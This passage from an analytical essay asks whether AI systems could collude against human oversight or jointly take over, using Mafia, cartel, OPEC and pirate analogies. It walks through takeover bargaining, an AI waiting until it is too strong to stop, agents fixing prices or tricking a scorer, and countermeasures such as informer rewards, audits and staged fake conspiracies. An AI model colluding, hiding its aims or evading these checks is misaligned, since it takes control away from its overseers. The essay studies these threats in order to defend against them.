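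That split lasts only while their relative strength stays the same. If the stronger system improves until it has a 95 percent chance of winning, it can expect 85 from a fight and has reason to break the new agreement too. AI systems might improve quickly and unevenly, so this could be a serious obstacle.

The weaker system can foresee the betrayal and might refuse to join. But if it is confident that the takeover will succeed and expects less than 20 under human control, it still does better by joining. The problem of dividing the gains makes a takeover less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

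*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that two superintelligences could jointly supervise the building of a third and hand it power in small steps until it can enforce their deal. This follows Schelling's advice to start with small bargains, and the two would lose little if the third misbehaved early. But if the third planned to betray them, it would wait until it was too strong to stop. So this solution also depends on the two being able to read the third's mind well enough to understand its aims.

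Criminals sometimes face a smaller version of the problem, as Rosario Riccobono did when his Corleonesi allies killed him. The comparison is also a better fit for less dramatic kinds of AI collusion. Agents that fix prices or trick a scorer leave human institutions in place, so they can expect to keep dealing with each other while facing the same opponent.

### Would AI systems inform on each other?

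Idowu and colleagues propose adapting leniency to AI agents, with smaller benefits for those that report later. Other agents could earn a bounty for finding collusion. The paper also describes a scheme for pricing agents. An overseer promises to make up the revenue lost by the first agent to cut its price, but only if its rivals retaliate. In theory, every agent then rushes to cut first, prices fall, and the overseer never has to pay.

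These are mostly proposals, and Idowu and colleagues list many ways they could fail. Agents might accuse innocent rivals, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards. An agent that has learned to collude without recognizing it as collusion would not report it.

False reports could be a problem even if nobody lies. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are colluding, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 5 percent of the innocent agents. It will flag about 59 agents in total, of which only nine are colluding. Each case needs checking, and an agent's report may consist of summaries or probabilities that are harder to verify than a company's emails.

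A reward also works only if the informer wants it and expects to receive it. An Italian collaborator can rely on a published law and a lawyer. An AI system that admitted to plotting would have only its developer's word that it wouldn't be retrained, and no court to appeal to. The developer's promise would therefore be unenforceable, like the agreement between AI systems that it was meant to break. Developers could make such promises more credible by keeping similar ones in less serious cases.

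The reward for informing also has to exceed what a selfish system expects to gain from a takeover. If its share in a takeover is worth 1,000 and the chance of success is 5 percent, a reliable reward worth more than 50 is enough. If the chance is 50 percent, the reward has to exceed 500. Rewards therefore work best while a takeover still looks unlikely.

Unlike criminals, AI systems can also be copies of one another, so they may all make the same decision. If 100 conspirators each have an independent 1 percent chance of informing, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. If they are copies that all decide alike, the chance is only 1 percent. This is a good reason to use models from different developers, as Idowu and colleagues recommend. They cite research in which larger and more varied groups of language models colluded less.

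Humans have some advantages over AI conspirators that the police never had over the Mafia. Humans can train an AI system to report collusion, record its messages, and stage thousands of fake conspiracies to see whether it joins. Idowu and colleagues also suggest random audits and frequent changes of partner, which make it harder for agents to build trust.

Some of these measures conflict. Hiding agents' identities from other agents prevents them from building reputations, but the overseer still has to know who they are to punish them. Restricting agents' messages could also stop an honest agent from reporting a scheme.

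### Which human cases carry over best?

The table ranks the human cases by how much of each would still apply to AI systems that have separate, lasting aims and work under human oversight. The ranking is a judgment, and it places groups higher if they depend less on human bodies, families and fear of violence.

| Rank | Human case | What carries over | What is missing or different |
|---|---|---|---|
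| 1 | Price-fixing firms | Secret cheating, and punishment through lost income | Some agents have no lasting interest in income |
| 2 | Cryptomarket traders | New names, ratings, escrow and exit scams | A seller with a new name is still the same person |
| 3 | OPEC | Unequal members bargaining over shares without an enforcer | A government can't copy itself or hide its identity |
| 4 | The 'Ndrangheta | Loyalty among members who are alike | Copies can be far more alike than brothers, and have no children to protect |
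| 5 | Pirates | Rules and shares agreed in advance | Pirates could take their money and go home |
| 6 | Mexican traffickers | Suspicion of informers, and promises that end with a leader | The fighting depended on gunmen and smuggling routes |
| 7 | Prison gangs | A group that answers for each member | Debtors couldn't leave and feared beatings |
| 8 | The Sicilian Mafia | A guarantor who earns fees from both sides | Its guarantees relied on a reputation for violence |

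The order would change under other conditions. If the AI systems were copies with identical aims, the 'Ndrangheta would move to the top and the price-fixing firms would fall close to the bottom, because the copies would have no cheating to deter. If the AI systems had already overthrown human institutions, OPEC would be the closest case, since its members also have to divide gains among themselves with no authority above them.
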